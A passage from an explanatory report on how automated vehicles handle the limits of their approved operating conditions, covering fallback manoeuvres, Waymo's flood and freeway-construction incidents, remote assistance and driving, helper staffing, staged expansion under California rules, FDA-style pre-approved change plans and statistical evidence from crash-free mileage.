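which gives 13.5 m/s, or about 48 km/h. At 55 km/h the car is inside its approved ODD but outside its restricted domain, so it should slow down. Once someone cleans the lens, the original limit applies again. The restriction can only remove conditions, so the car never grants itself authority that a regulator hasn't approved.

This works only if the car detects the mud and its engineers have already worked out which abilities depend on the camera. The causal-risk method includes a suitable map, which links each ability, such as detecting an obstacle, to the abilities and conditions it relies on. An engineer could follow the links from a damaged sensor to find the speeds and weather in which the car should no longer operate.

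### Slowing down, rerouting, asking or stopping

At the edge of its domain, a car has four main options, and each suits different circumstances.

Slowing down helps if a lower speed brings the car back within its approved conditions, as with the mud or the wet road limited to 40 km/h. It is quick and leaves other options open, but it doesn't help if the condition is unacceptable at any speed, such as a flood deep enough to carry the car away.

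Rerouting avoids the problem altogether, but the car needs warning before the last exit. That warning usually comes from forecasts, maps or reports from other cars, because the car's own sensors cover only a short stretch of road.

The car can request help from a driver, or from a remote worker if the car is empty. Getting help takes time, so the car must be able to stay safe while it waits.

Stopping is the last resort when the other options fail or there is no time for them. A minimal risk manoeuvre, which brings the vehicle to a stop, needs a suitable place to end. During a storm in Atlanta in May 2026, a robotaxi trying to pull over for safety drove into a flooded church car park and got stuck, according to its passenger, as reported in AJC's *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026).

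### Stopping in fast traffic

A stopped car on a motorway endangers the drivers behind it. For example, a faster version of the motorway feature might stop the car in the middle lane in heavy spray, when drivers can see 150 metres ahead. A driver approaches at 130 km/h, takes two seconds to react and brakes at 4 m/s² on the wet road. The table compares this case with one in which the automated car slows to 60 km/h and keeps going.

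| | Car stopped | Car moving at 60 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Gap closed while the driver reacts | 72 m | 39 m |
| Gap closed while she brakes | 163 m | 47 m |
| Total | 235 m | 86 m |
| Result with 150 m of visibility | Collision at about 94 km/h | No collision |

The stationary car is far more dangerous, even though an engineer might record it as having reached a minimal risk condition. If the automated car can still steer and detect obstacles at 60 km/h, it should carry on to the hard shoulder or the next exit. If it can't see at all, driving on may be worse than stopping. The choice therefore depends on what the car can still do and on the traffic behind it, and a rule that always ends in a stop accounts for neither. The lane-change requirement for faster cars in UN Regulation No. 157 partly addresses this.

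Unplanned stops have already caused trouble at lower speeds. A power cut in San Francisco in 2025 left robotaxis from Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, stranded in the middle of streets. Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026) reports that at least a hundred Baidu robotaxis stopped abruptly in traffic in a Chinese city in April 2026. One cause can stop many cars at once when a fleet follows the same rule.

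### Robotaxis on flooded roads

Waymo's cars have no driver to take over, so they have to recognise a flood and respond to it themselves. On 4 April 2026, crews pulled an empty Waymo out of high water in San Antonio, Texas. On 20 April, another empty car drove onto a flooded road in the city and Salado Creek swept it away. Crews recovered it four days later, according to WPXI's *Recall alert* (2026).

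According to Waymo, the second car detected water that it might not be able to cross on a road with a 40 mph (64 km/h) limit, then "proceeded at reduced speed". Waymo's account appears in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a filing with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US vehicle safety regulator. Waymo described the defect in the same way, saying that its cars might slow but not stop for such water on faster roads.

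A better flood sensor might therefore have made no difference. The car slowed down when it needed to stop or turn back. Slowing is a reasonable response to a puddle, and the software had identified the water only as *potentially* impassable, so slowing may have been a compromise between treating it as a puddle and treating it as impassable. Waymo left the filing's entry for the cause blank. The restriction to faster roads suggests that the danger of stopping in traffic may have influenced the design, though this is a guess. Waymo did identify a similar trade-off in a later recall, issued after cars drove into motorway construction zones. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes those cases to giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards, failing to recognise the construction zone, or both.

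Waymo responded to the San Antonio flood on the same day by narrowing the conditions its cars could operate in. It used weather-related controls and map changes to keep them off fast roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding. On 24 April its safety board decided to recall 3,791 automated driving systems. Waymo owned every affected car, so it could restrict the whole fleet without involving other owners. It was still developing a permanent remedy when it filed the report. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026) adds that the company was working on further software safeguards and was providing more than half a million trips a week, so cars entering floods were a very small share of its traffic.

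The restrictions depended on knowing where floods were likely, but a storm in Atlanta on 20 May came too quickly for that. An empty Waymo got stuck in floodwater before the National Weather Service issued any flood warning and before Waymo's own triggers took effect, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Waymo suspends Atlanta service after sudden downpour traps driverless car*. Waymo told AJC that official alerts were only one input to its weather monitoring.

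The passenger whose car had tried to pull over into the car park got stuck twice more on the same trip. Once, she told AJC, the car drove into a flooded road at normal speed. If she is right, it didn't slow down as the San Antonio car had, which suggests that it failed to detect the water or misjudged its depth. We can't tell which from her account, because a passenger can't see what the software registered. Under a bridge, the car took the lane with more water while other traffic was moving more easily through the next lane. Remote staff twice had to reverse the car to free it.

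Waymo suspended service in six cities after that week's storms, but in November it had more warning. As heavy rain approached San Francisco on 18 November, the company tracked the storm, reduced the number of cars on the road and then paused the service at about 11 a.m., according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026), an entry in a register of AI incidents. One car still blocked a flooded junction, and another broke down elsewhere in the city. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) describes several cars causing traffic jams because they couldn't get through flooded streets.

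Reducing the fleet exposes fewer cars to a flood, but it doesn't change how the remaining cars behave when they reach the water. Forecasts also can't predict every flood. AJC asked Waymo how a car would respond to flooding not caused by weather, such as from a burst water main, and the company did not answer. Weather controls would not keep a car away from such a flood, so the car would have to detect the water and stop by itself.

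## Can a distant human extend what the system may do?

A robotaxi that has stopped at the edge of its approved conditions still has to get out of the way, and nobody on board can drive it. The operator can send a recovery crew, which takes time, or have someone in an office help over a mobile connection. If that person can deal with what the car can't, remote help might also allow the car to operate in places where it isn't approved to operate alone.

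### Remote assistance and remote driving

In remote assistance, a distant person answers a question or suggests a path, and the vehicle keeps driving itself. Control transfers only in remote driving, where the person steers and brakes from a desk with screens, pedals and a wheel.

According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), its remote helpers respond when a car sends a request, rather than watching continuously, and the car can use or reject their answer. Some US staff can also prompt a stopped car to move out of a traffic lane at 2 mph, but Waymo told US Senator Edward J. Markey that this had never happened outside training, as reported in Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). Tesla lets its remote staff drive its cars at up to 10 mph, as it disclosed to Markey when his office questioned seven companies for *Remote Back Seat Operators*.

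Delay matters most in remote driving, because the driver sees the road as it was a moment ago and her commands arrive a moment late. Waymo's median delay is 150 milliseconds each way for helpers in the US and 250 for those abroad. If a remote driver had the shorter delay each way, a car at 35 mph (56 km/h) would travel 4.7 metres during the two delays, plus the distance it covered while she reacted. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but found no equivalent figure for assistance. A stationary car can easily wait half a second for a helper to identify which lane is closed, but an answer about whether the junction is clear may be out of date by the time it arrives.

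If the link fails during remote driving, nobody is driving, so the car must detect the loss and stop by itself, whereas during remote assistance the car still has control. Several companies told Markey's office that their cars go to a minimal risk condition, typically by pulling over, when they can't reach a helper in time. The office objects that this assumes the car can pull over without help.

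All seven companies also said that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. Markey's office doubts this because US accident investigators found that a Waymo car had illegally passed a school bus after a helper gave it wrong information. A car can reject a suggested path that runs through a wall it has detected, but it is much less able to check a helper's answer to a question it couldn't resolve itself.

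### Choosing by operating conditions

Hans and Walter (2025), in *Remote Assistance or Remote Driving*, argue that companies tend to choose whichever form of help is easier to integrate. They would instead start from the ODD, list the situations in it that the vehicle can't handle, and choose the help that resolves them. Their example is a level 4 lorry that travels between depots, mostly on motorways. They sort its operating conditions into the six layers of the PEGASUS framework.

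| Layer | Better form of help | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Road | Remote driving | A person can drive a long stretch without lane markings |
| Signs, signals, toll stations | Depends on the task | Driving avoids a stop at complex junctions, but advice is enough at a toll station |
| Roadworks and accidents | Remote driving | A person can take over the whole task |
| Moving traffic | Mostly neither | There is too little time to hand over |
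| Weather and light | Depends on the task | Driving helps in poor visibility, advice helps with rerouting |
| Network coverage | Assistance | It tolerates delays and dropouts |

For assistance to work, the vehicle must already be able to drive in the conditions concerned. In Hans and Walter's account, advice at best restores the vehicle's normal performance, while a remote driver can add to it. They therefore propose combining the vehicle with a remote driver, an idea from their own earlier paper of 2024. The vehicle would drive where the network is poor, and the person would take over where the traffic situation is too confusing for the software:

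joint domain = vehicle's domain ∪ remote driver's domain

If a motorway route has roadworks at one point and no mobile signal at another, an automated lorry that can't get through the roadworks alone can still complete the trip with a remote driver's help. The remote driver takes it through the roadworks, and the lorry drives itself where there is no signal. If the roadworks move into the stretch without a signal, neither can get the lorry through them.

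The formula is too generous, because the link can also fail while the remote driver is steering through the roadworks. The lorry then has to stop by itself in conditions that it was not designed to drive in. A safer joint domain would include the remote driver's conditions only where the vehicle can still stop safely unaided:

joint domain = vehicle's domain ∪ (remote driver's domain ∩ conditions where the vehicle can stop safely)

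A single narrow lane between concrete barriers, with traffic close behind, might fail that test.

Hans and Walter based their conclusions on reasoning about one trucking case, without a trial, and Hans works for Vay, which develops remote driving. Their preference for remote driving over advice at roadworks depends on the remote driver taking over while the lorry is moving. If the lorry has to stop first, remote driving loses much of its advantage. They don't say when a takeover on the move would be safe. Drivers already sitting in the car often need several seconds to take over, and a remote driver may not have seen the road before the request.

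### Remote drivers in Las Vegas

A remote driver can extend the system's operating domain only if people can drive well from a desk. *Evaluation of Remote Driver Performance in Urban Environment Operational Design Domains* (Hans, Walter and Adamy, 2025) reports on 14 trained drivers who covered 24,221.5 km on public streets in Las Vegas using Vay's system. The study counted harsh events, such as braking harder than 2.5 metres per second squared, and measured how many kilometres each driver covered per minute.

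Harsh events became rarer over roughly the first 600 km of experience. Average speed rose during the first 300 km and levelled off at 21 to 25 km/h from about 400 km. The correlation between experience and daily harsh braking fell from 0.37 over the first 200 km to 0.01 over the first 500. Hans and colleagues interpret this fall as learning, which is puzzling because a positive correlation means that harsh braking increased with experience. The counts are per day, so they may partly reflect how far people drove each day.

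The study also compared drivers who had trained for a particular area with drivers who had only general training. The area-trained drivers drove 110 km per sharp left steering event, and the others drove 19 km. However, the area-trained drivers covered about 1,833 km in an area with 9 km of streets, enough to drive every street about 200 times. The others drove a similar distance in an area with 1,767 km of streets. Familiarity or easier streets could therefore explain much of the difference, and Hans and colleagues acknowledge that the larger area may have skewed the comparison.

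All the driving took place in daylight and dry weather, with a good connection, on streets with speed limits of up to 35 mph. The researchers excluded data from conventional driving, so the study can't establish whether remote drivers are as safe as drivers in the car. It also didn't test taking over from an automated system, which the joint domain requires.

### How many helpers does a fleet need?

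A helper can cover more vehicles than a remote driver because a helper is busy only while answering a question, while a remote driver is busy for the whole drive. In *An Agent-Based Discrete Event Simulation of Teleoperated Driving in Freight Transport Operations* (2023), 125 remote drivers did the work of 250 lorry drivers by using the gaps between trips. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 helpers on duty for 3,000 vehicles, or about one for every 43.

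*Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* (2024) estimates staffing with queueing theory, starting from the ratio

A = λ/μ

where λ is the number of requests per minute and μ is the number that one helper can answer per minute. If nobody has to wait, A is the average number of busy helpers. Suppose each of 1,000 vehicles asks once every two hours and each answer takes one minute. Then λ is 1,000/120, or 8.3, and about eight helpers are busy on average.

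Eight helpers would not be enough, because requests sometimes bunch up by chance. If requests arrive independently, then by a standard queueing formula, 14 helpers are needed for about 95% of vehicles to get an immediate answer.

A shared event makes the requests correlated. If all 1,000 vehicles ask within five minutes, 200 requests arrive per minute and the fleet needs about 200 helpers. With only 14 helpers, 930 vehicles would be waiting after five minutes, and the last would wait more than an hour.

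*How to Staff When Customers Arrive in Batches* (2019) models such surges for driverless taxis. For a fleet of 1,000, even with requests arriving 500 at a time, it estimates that the operator needs at most one helper per car, which is as many people as ordinary taxis need. A company that staffed for the worst surge could lose much of the saving from removing the driver, and most of its helpers would usually have nothing to do.

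### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns to cross, but sometimes a car asks a remote helper to confirm that it should cross and waits for an answer.

In a timeline for California's transport regulator, Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. Some signals were out from noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose far above the usual volume, answers slowed, and some cars waited at junctions. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

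The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in the affected area. After more than 96% of those stops, the car drove on by itself, and staff or others had to retrieve the rest manually. The total includes cars held up by ordinary congestion, so not every stop involved a dark signal.

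The staffing example suggests why a queue could form. If all 829 cars had asked for a minute of help within five minutes, Waymo would have needed about 166 helpers, more than twice as many as it had worldwide two months later. But the surge began about five hours after the first signals failed, so the real pattern was less sudden. Cars could also ask more than once, because a car that got an answer might soon reach another dark signal. Outsiders can't check the calculation against the actual load because Waymo did not tell the regulator how many requests it received or how many helpers were on duty, and all seven companies refused to tell Markey's office how often their helpers intervene.

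Reports from the city describe more disruption than Waymo's figures convey. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that city dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times and that emergency staff once waited 53 minutes on hold. SFCTA, the county's transport authority, reports that Waymo blamed the same surge for the slow hotline. Waymo told the regulator that it knew of two cases in which emergency workers had moved its cars. That figure leaves out vehicles that were stuck behind a Waymo car. *SF leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during Dec. power outage* (Wang, 2026) quotes a city supervisor describing video of fire trucks and buses stuck this way.

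Some robotaxis also blocked other robotaxis. According to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first. Even a large number of helpers might not do this if they deal with each car separately.

Waymo's main remedy was to give the vehicle more authority. Waymo can now mark a region as having a power cut, so cars there have an explanation for the dark signals and can cross with fewer requests for confirmation. It also added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests, so staff can respond sooner. Waymo did not announce extra helpers in either of its accounts. It described the confirmations as a precaution from its early deployment that it was adjusting to the size of its fleet.

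Whether the change is safe depends largely on how often helpers had refused a crossing. If they approved nearly every one, the check added delay and little protection. If they regularly stopped bad crossings, cars will now make some of them, possibly at junctions where police are directing traffic. Waymo's accounts don't include the refusal rate.

The remedy is also specific to power cuts. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argues in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should now require proof that the cars could handle an earthquake. An earthquake could damage roads and the mobile network as well as the traffic lights, and extra helpers can't assist a car that has lost its connection.

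### A ship's master ashore

Ships usually give a distant operator more time than cars do, but a ship in mid-ocean may be days away from a recovery crew. In May 2026 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, adopted a safety code for autonomous and remotely operated ships, the MASS Code. It took effect on 1 July 2026 as a non-mandatory code for cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage or more, according to the U.S. Coast Guard (2026). After a trial phase to gather experience, IMO expects to adopt a mandatory version by 1 July 2030, which would enter into force on 1 January 2032, according to its *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026).

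The code, whose text is in IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th session* (2026), provides for remote operations centres with their own certificates and surveys, so approval covers the staff's workplace as well as the ship. It defines an override as taking over functions under autonomous or remote operation. When a ship can't stay within its operational envelope (its stated capabilities and limits), it enters a fallback state that its operators have defined in advance. They must also plan how the ship will remain safe in that state and eventually recover from it.

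The shipping news site gCaptain reports that an earlier IMO review left the legal role of the master, the ship's captain, unresolved. The adopted code keeps a designated master, who may be aboard or in a remote operations centre, according to gCaptain. IMO says the master retains overall responsibility at all times, even when not on board. Giving the software control of the ship therefore doesn't remove the human in command.

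This arrangement is hard to reconcile with the rule that responsibility should not exceed ability. If the connection fails, a master ashore is still responsible for the ship but can no longer steer it or override its software. She can influence what happens only through decisions made before the failure, such as whether to let the ship sail with that fallback plan. If she were responsible for several ships, a storm could make them all need her attention at once.

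## How are a system's limits widened in practice?

A remote helper can get one robotaxi past a set of roadworks, but the next car will need help too. For the whole fleet to drive there unaided, the developer has to add the new conditions to the ODD. Developers usually do this in stages, and expose the system to more risk only as evidence builds up.

### From a definition to public use

The motorway car from earlier sections may drive only on dry roads, and its manufacturer wants to let it drive in rain of up to 2.5 millimetres an hour. The manufacturer would usually proceed as follows.

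| Stage | What happens | Evidence for moving on |
|---|---|---|
| Name the conditions | Engineers add light rain to the ODD | The car can measure rain well enough to recognise the limit |
| Find the hazards | They list longer braking distances, spray and hidden lane markings | Every hazard has a planned response and a test |
| Simulation and test track | The car drives through simulated showers and brakes on a wet track | It reaches pass marks set beforehand, and the simulator agrees with the track |
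| Supervised driving | Trained drivers watch the car on public roads in real rain | The car would have coped without their interventions |
| Restricted use | Employees use the feature as customers would | Takeovers and automatic stops work without a trained supervisor |
| Public use | Any owner can use the feature in light rain | Results in service match those of the earlier stages |

A track test checks the simulator as well as the car. If the simulator predicts that the car can stop from 60 km/h in 48 metres on a wet road, but the real car needs 56, then any simulated wet-road stop from that speed with less than eight metres to spare would have been a collision on a real road.

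Supervised driving is harder to interpret, because a good supervisor prevents the failures that the engineers want to count. Suppose she brakes ten times in a month. The engineers can replay each case in simulation without her braking. If the simulated car stops by itself nine times and hits a traffic cone once, they have one failure to fix. A month with no interventions may mean that the car drives well or that the supervisor has stopped paying attention.

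When only employees can ride in a self-driving car, road workers and other drivers are still exposed to risks they didn't volunteer for. This stage protects them only by keeping the number of trips small.

Public use means many more trips. A fault that appears once a year in a fleet of 50 cars appears about once a week in a fleet of 2,600. Some problems will therefore surface only after the launch, so the developer needs to be able to return to the previous stage.

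### California's requirements

California wrote parts of this sequence into its rules in April 2026. A manufacturer must test with a safety driver and then without one before it applies to run a commercial driverless service, according to the California Department of Motor Vehicles' *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Each testing phase requires at least 50,000 miles for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones. The manufacturer must also prepare a safety case, a structured argument that the hardware, software and operations are safe.

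Widening an existing permit takes less driving. The California DMV's *Order to Adopt* sets the minimum at 25,000 test miles for most light vehicles and 250,000 for heavy ones, and requires an updated safety case. The supporting data may come from road tests or simulation. The manufacturer may drive the miles with or without a safety driver, so the mileage rule doesn't require it to repeat both stages.

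A hundred cars driving at 65 mph (105 km/h) would cover 25,000 miles in about four hours, though whether that distance can establish that a car is safe is a statistical question. The requirement that the miles cover the whole of the intended ODD may be harder to meet. A company that tested only by day would not meet it if the new domain included motorways at night, when crews often close lanes.

The manufacturer must also certify that its vehicles are designed to be incapable of driving themselves outside the ODD. A map makes this fairly easy for a geographic boundary, but for a condition such as flooding, the certification is only as reliable as the car's ability to detect water.

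### Waymo's move to freeways

Waymo already had a long record on city streets when it stepped up its freeway tests of passenger cars in 2023, with a trained specialist on board. By January 2024 its cars and lorries had driven millions of freeway miles in this way. The next stage was to let employees in Phoenix ride on freeways with nobody at the wheel, according to Waymo's *From surface streets to freeways, safely expanding our rider-only testing* (2024). Engadget's *Waymo's autonomous robotaxis are starting to merge onto LA freeways* (2025) reports that employees in Los Angeles could do the same a year later.

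Waymo first opened freeway routes to the public on 12 November 2025, in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco area, starting with riders who had opted in to new features. It declined to give a timetable for other cities, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo Launches Driverless Robotaxis on Freeways in First for US* (2025). A local television station tried and failed to book a freeway ride in Los Angeles, and it was unclear how many riders had access, according to FOX 11's *Driverless Waymo taxis begin operating on Los Angeles freeways*.

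Waymo justified its public launch of freeway rides by citing its testing, its operational preparation and the millions of freeway miles it had driven, including trips with employees and guests. But its announcement, *Taking riders further, safely with freeways* (2025), doesn't give a failure rate or a pass mark. Outsiders can use such announcements to work out the order of the stages, but not the results that led the company to move from one stage to the next.

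On 18 May 2026, Waymo cars drove into construction zones on California freeways, and the company paused freeway service in all its cities that week. It recalled almost 3,900 vehicles over the problem in June, resumed freeway service in July, and added freeways in Austin, Texas, in September.

On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered a closed construction zone on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass Highway Patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic. The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* gives the dates. The DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, and Waymo stopped driverless freeway service elsewhere too. According to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, Waymo planned to continue freeway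 tests with specialists behind the wheel, which put its freeway driving back at the stage it had reached in 2023.

The staged release had still served a purpose, since Waymo reported no injuries or collisions in the November construction-zone cases on Route 101. But after nearly two years of driverless freeway rides by employees, the cars did not respond reliably to lane closures. The tests may have missed the problem because closures are temporary, so a car can drive the same stretch safely for months before it meets one. Or the tests may have revealed the problem and Waymo judged it rare enough to accept. Waymo's launch announcement doesn't mention roadworks, so it doesn't show which explanation is right.

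Evidence for a wider ODD should come from the added conditions themselves, because a large total can hide a poor record in the new part. Waymo's overall record, for example, doesn't show how well its cars handle construction zones on freeways. In May the company said that its cars drove through construction zones more than 10,000 times a day, according to Fox Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns*. Most of those zones were probably on city streets, where Waymo does much more of its driving. A car that can steer around a trench at 25 mph may still misread a row of cones closing a lane when it is travelling at 65 mph.

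The return to freeways in July is the most doubtful step. The DMV noted that the November incidents happened after Waymo had taken corrective action for similar ones in May. The new incidents don't prove that the fix did nothing, since it may have made such failures rarer. To judge the fix, an outsider would need to know how many freeway closures the cars had encountered since July and how many they had handled correctly. Before allowing another return, a cautious regulator might ask for replays of every known failure and for supervised drives through many real closures, both by day and at night.

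### Snow

A developer can keep cars off freeways by leaving those roads out of their routes, but snow can start when a car is halfway through a trip on approved roads. Extending service to snow in stages therefore requires limits on weather as well as roads, and the car must be able to cope if the forecast is wrong.

Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) divides the company's work on snow into four steps: understanding the problem, designing a solution, validating it and expanding the service. In the first step, Waymo treats snow as a range of conditions, from a light dusting to a whiteout, with slush, ice and ploughed banks in between. An ODD entry that simply permits "snow" would cover all of them. Waymo's cars collected tens of thousands of miles of data in places such as upstate New York and the Sierra Nevada.

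For the second step, Waymo developed software that distinguishes snow, slush, ice and clear road, and adjusts speed, acceleration and braking when the tyres lose grip. Heating and automatic cleaning are meant to keep the sensors clear without the car having to pull over. Each car also shares its measurements with the rest of the fleet in its city, so a car that slides on a bridge could warn the others.

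Waymo validates its system on public roads, on closed tracks and in simulation. On a closed track, engineers can make a car lose traction on ice without endangering anyone, and simulation lets them keep working on winter driving through the summer. Finally, Waymo opens the service with guidelines on when the cars may operate in local conditions. It doesn't publish a pass mark for any of these steps, such as how well the software must distinguish ice from wet tarmac.

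A company can also start service in a snowy city before its cars are allowed to drive in snow. In July 2026 Waymo announced driverless rides for Denver and three other cities (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Waymo to offer driverless rides in four more US cities*). The announcement is not evidence that the cars will be allowed to drive there in a snowstorm, since Waymo could exclude snow at first and add it later.

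### Permission and actual use

Waymo needs approval from two California agencies before it can charge for driverless rides in a new area. The DMV judges whether the cars are safe on the road and approves the operational design domain (ODD). The California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates passenger carriers, then reviews a passenger safety plan that covers matters such as how riders find the right car, how they get help and what happens if someone threatens them. *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (Huneycutt, 2026) records how Waymo's permitted area grew.

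| Area | DMV approval | Commission approval |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco and part of San Mateo County | By December 2022 | 10 August 2023 |
| Parts of Los Angeles and more of the San Francisco Peninsula | 11 January 2024 | 1 March 2024 |
| More of the Peninsula, including San José | 17 March 2025 | 19 May 2025 |
| Large additional parts of Northern and Southern California | 21 November 2025 | 14 August 2026 |

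The last approval also covered a new vehicle, the Ojai. That approval took almost nine months, partly because Waymo waited more than two months to apply to the Commission. Commission staff also asked for more information about children riding alone and about passengers' safety during major disruptions.

San Diego's public transport operator objected that stalled robotaxis could block its buses and trams, and cited the San Francisco power cut of December 2025. The Commission's staff rejected the objection as outside their authority and noted that road safety was the DMV's responsibility. But the DMV had approved the expansion a month before the power cut provided the clearest evidence of the problem, and the Commission could consider only the problem's effect on passengers. The DMV could still have reconsidered its approval, but the process didn't require it to.

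The August approval allowed Waymo to operate across 18 counties and more than triple its service area around Los Angeles and San Francisco, but Waymo did not do so immediately. A spokesperson said that expansion would be "gradual and guided by its safety framework" (Los Angeles Times, *Waymo wins approval for drastic expansion in Los Angeles, Bay Area regions*). Waymo had legal permission to operate in both San Diego and Sacramento, but it planned to start in San Diego later that summer and was still validating its technology in Sacramento.

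The gap between approval and public service may have been even longer for freeways. According to the California Public Utilities Commission's *Draft Resolution TL-19144*, Waymo's approved ODD in 2023 included roads with speed limits of up to 65 mph, in rain and fog and at any hour. Urban freeways in the state commonly have a 65 mph limit. If the approval did cover them, Waymo waited more than two years to offer freeway rides to the public. In that case, the company largely decided when each stage began.

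Broad permission lets a company open one district, watch for problems and close it again without asking a regulator each time. But the regulator judges the whole area at the start, when there is least evidence, and may have no formal role when the company removes the specialists or admits the public. Under the 2026 rules, the DMV can limit fleet size, location, speed and weather when public safety requires it. After a problem, it could use that power to set the stages itself, as its freeway ban effectively does.

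### What outsiders can check

Outsiders can check the legal limits more easily than they can check how a company uses them. California's DMV publishes the areas and conditions approved for companies that test driverless cars. One entry in its *Autonomous vehicle testing permit holders* covers more than 20 cities in and around Los Angeles, at all hours, at all speeds and in "all rain, fog, and other conditions". When limits are that wide, outsiders can learn very little from the list about where or in what weather the cars actually drive.

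The new data rules should help, because they require companies to report system failures, hard braking, immobilised vehicles and miles driven. These figures would be most useful if companies reported them separately for the added conditions and the old ones. A fleet with 20 failures in ten million miles has a low overall rate, but if 15 of them happened in the 100,000 miles it drove on freeways, it failed about 300 times as often per mile there as elsewhere.

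Companies disclose the order of their stages. In an announcement about Dallas, Waymo described driverless freeway testing as "the final step" before offering those routes to the public. Residents therefore know what to expect and can notice if the company skips a stage, but they can't check whether the stage lasted long enough, because a company can call any amount of testing a final step.

### Commercial pressure

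Waymo had strong commercial reasons to open freeways. A trip from Phoenix's airport to the north of Scottsdale can be 50% faster by freeway, and passengers compare robotaxis with Uber and Lyft. Waymo began serving over a million rides a month in spring 2025, and its *2025 year in review* (2025) puts it on course for its public target of a million rides a week by the end of 2026.

Waymo was providing about 500,000 rides a week when it paused freeway service in May 2026. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo suspends all freeway rides over safety* (2026) describes freeways and airports as important for the company's expansion. In November, Waymo was still providing just over half a million rides a week. To reach its target, it would have had to almost double that number in about six weeks, without freeways.

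This doesn't prove that the target changed the date of any launch. Waymo kept the public off freeways for 22 months after announcing employee rides, and it decided on the May pause itself, at a time when it badly needed to grow. The decisions to return in July and to add Austin in September are easier to question, since the company was behind on its target and the November incidents resembled those in May. But a company that believed its fix had worked would have made the same decisions.

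Pressure to launch is hardest to rule out when nobody outside the company knows the criteria, because outsiders can't tell whether a launch met every criterion or managers relaxed one. The simplest protection is to record the criteria for passing before the tests begin, preferably with someone who has no stake in the launch date.

### Approving a change in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve changes to a medical device in advance. A maker normally needs a new FDA review before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, which is awkward for AI software that a developer may want to retrain several times a year. The FDA can therefore authorise a predetermined change control plan together with the device. The plan describes the intended changes and how the maker will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. If a change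 follows the plan and passes its tests, the maker can release it without another application.

Suppose a program marks possible lung tumours on scans for a radiologist to check, and it works with two makes of scanner. A plan might let the developer add a third make if the program finds at least 95% of the tumours in a fresh set of scans, with no more false alarms than before. If it finds only 93%, the developer can't lower the pass mark and release it anyway.

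The plan has to be specific, because the FDA can't assess a promise to "improve the program with new data" without knowing what would change or whether the tests were suitable. The changes must also keep the device within its intended use. Adding a scanner might qualify, but letting the program send a diagnosis to patients without a radiologist would not, because the program would be making a decision that a doctor used to make.

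A similar plan for the motorway car might cover raising the rain limit from 2.5 to 4 millimetres an hour, and require a set stopping distance and lane-detection rate. This kind of plan would be a poor way to approve a move from city streets to freeways, where engineers are less likely to know all the hazards in advance. If nobody thought of lane closures when writing the plan, the car could pass every test and still drive into a closed lane.

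The maker generally runs the tests itself, so advance approval still requires trusting the maker. For example, it could choose scans from a hospital with unusually clear images. A good plan specifies where the test data must come from and bars the developers from training on that data.

### Reviewing the first cases

Another way to widen a medical system's authority is to have a doctor review its first decisions. For example, a doctor might review the first 200 renewals that a repeat-prescription program proposes for each type of medicine, before they take effect. The program would then handle that type without review only if the doctor agreed with nearly all of them.

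This resembles supervised driving, but the doctor has time to study each case and can correct a mistake before it reaches the patient. She also judges whole decisions, whereas a safety driver may have to guess whether the car was about to brake. The record is also easier for an outsider to check, if the clinic publishes how often the doctor disagreed with the system and why.

Reviewing each type of medicine in a separate batch keeps good results on an easy type from hiding poor results on a difficult one. Two hundred correct renewals of a skin cream would be little evidence that the system can safely renew blood thinners, for which a wrong dose can cause serious bleeding. Even a batch for a single type may not include a patient with a rare combination of illnesses.

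The doctor may also read less carefully after 150 correct renewals, and the program will then seem to improve because she catches fewer of its mistakes. The clinic could test her by adding a few deliberately wrong renewals to the batch and blocking any she approves. It should also keep checking a sample after the program starts to act alone, because some harm, such as gradual kidney damage, may appear only months after the doctor approved the renewal.

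## How much evidence does a wider domain need?

Suppose a company drives the minimum 25,000 test miles that California requires for a wider permit, all in the new conditions, without a crash. A car that crashed once every 10,000 miles on average would still have an 8% chance of doing the same. American drivers have a reported crash only about once every 530,000 miles, based on figures in Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety*.

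### The zero-event bound

A clean record rules out high crash rates but not moderate ones. If a car has r events per mile, and every mile carries the same independent risk, the chance of no events in n miles is

(1 − r)ⁿ ≈ e^(−rn)

This chance falls to 5% when rn is about 3. The 95% upper limit on the rate is therefore

r ≤ 3/n

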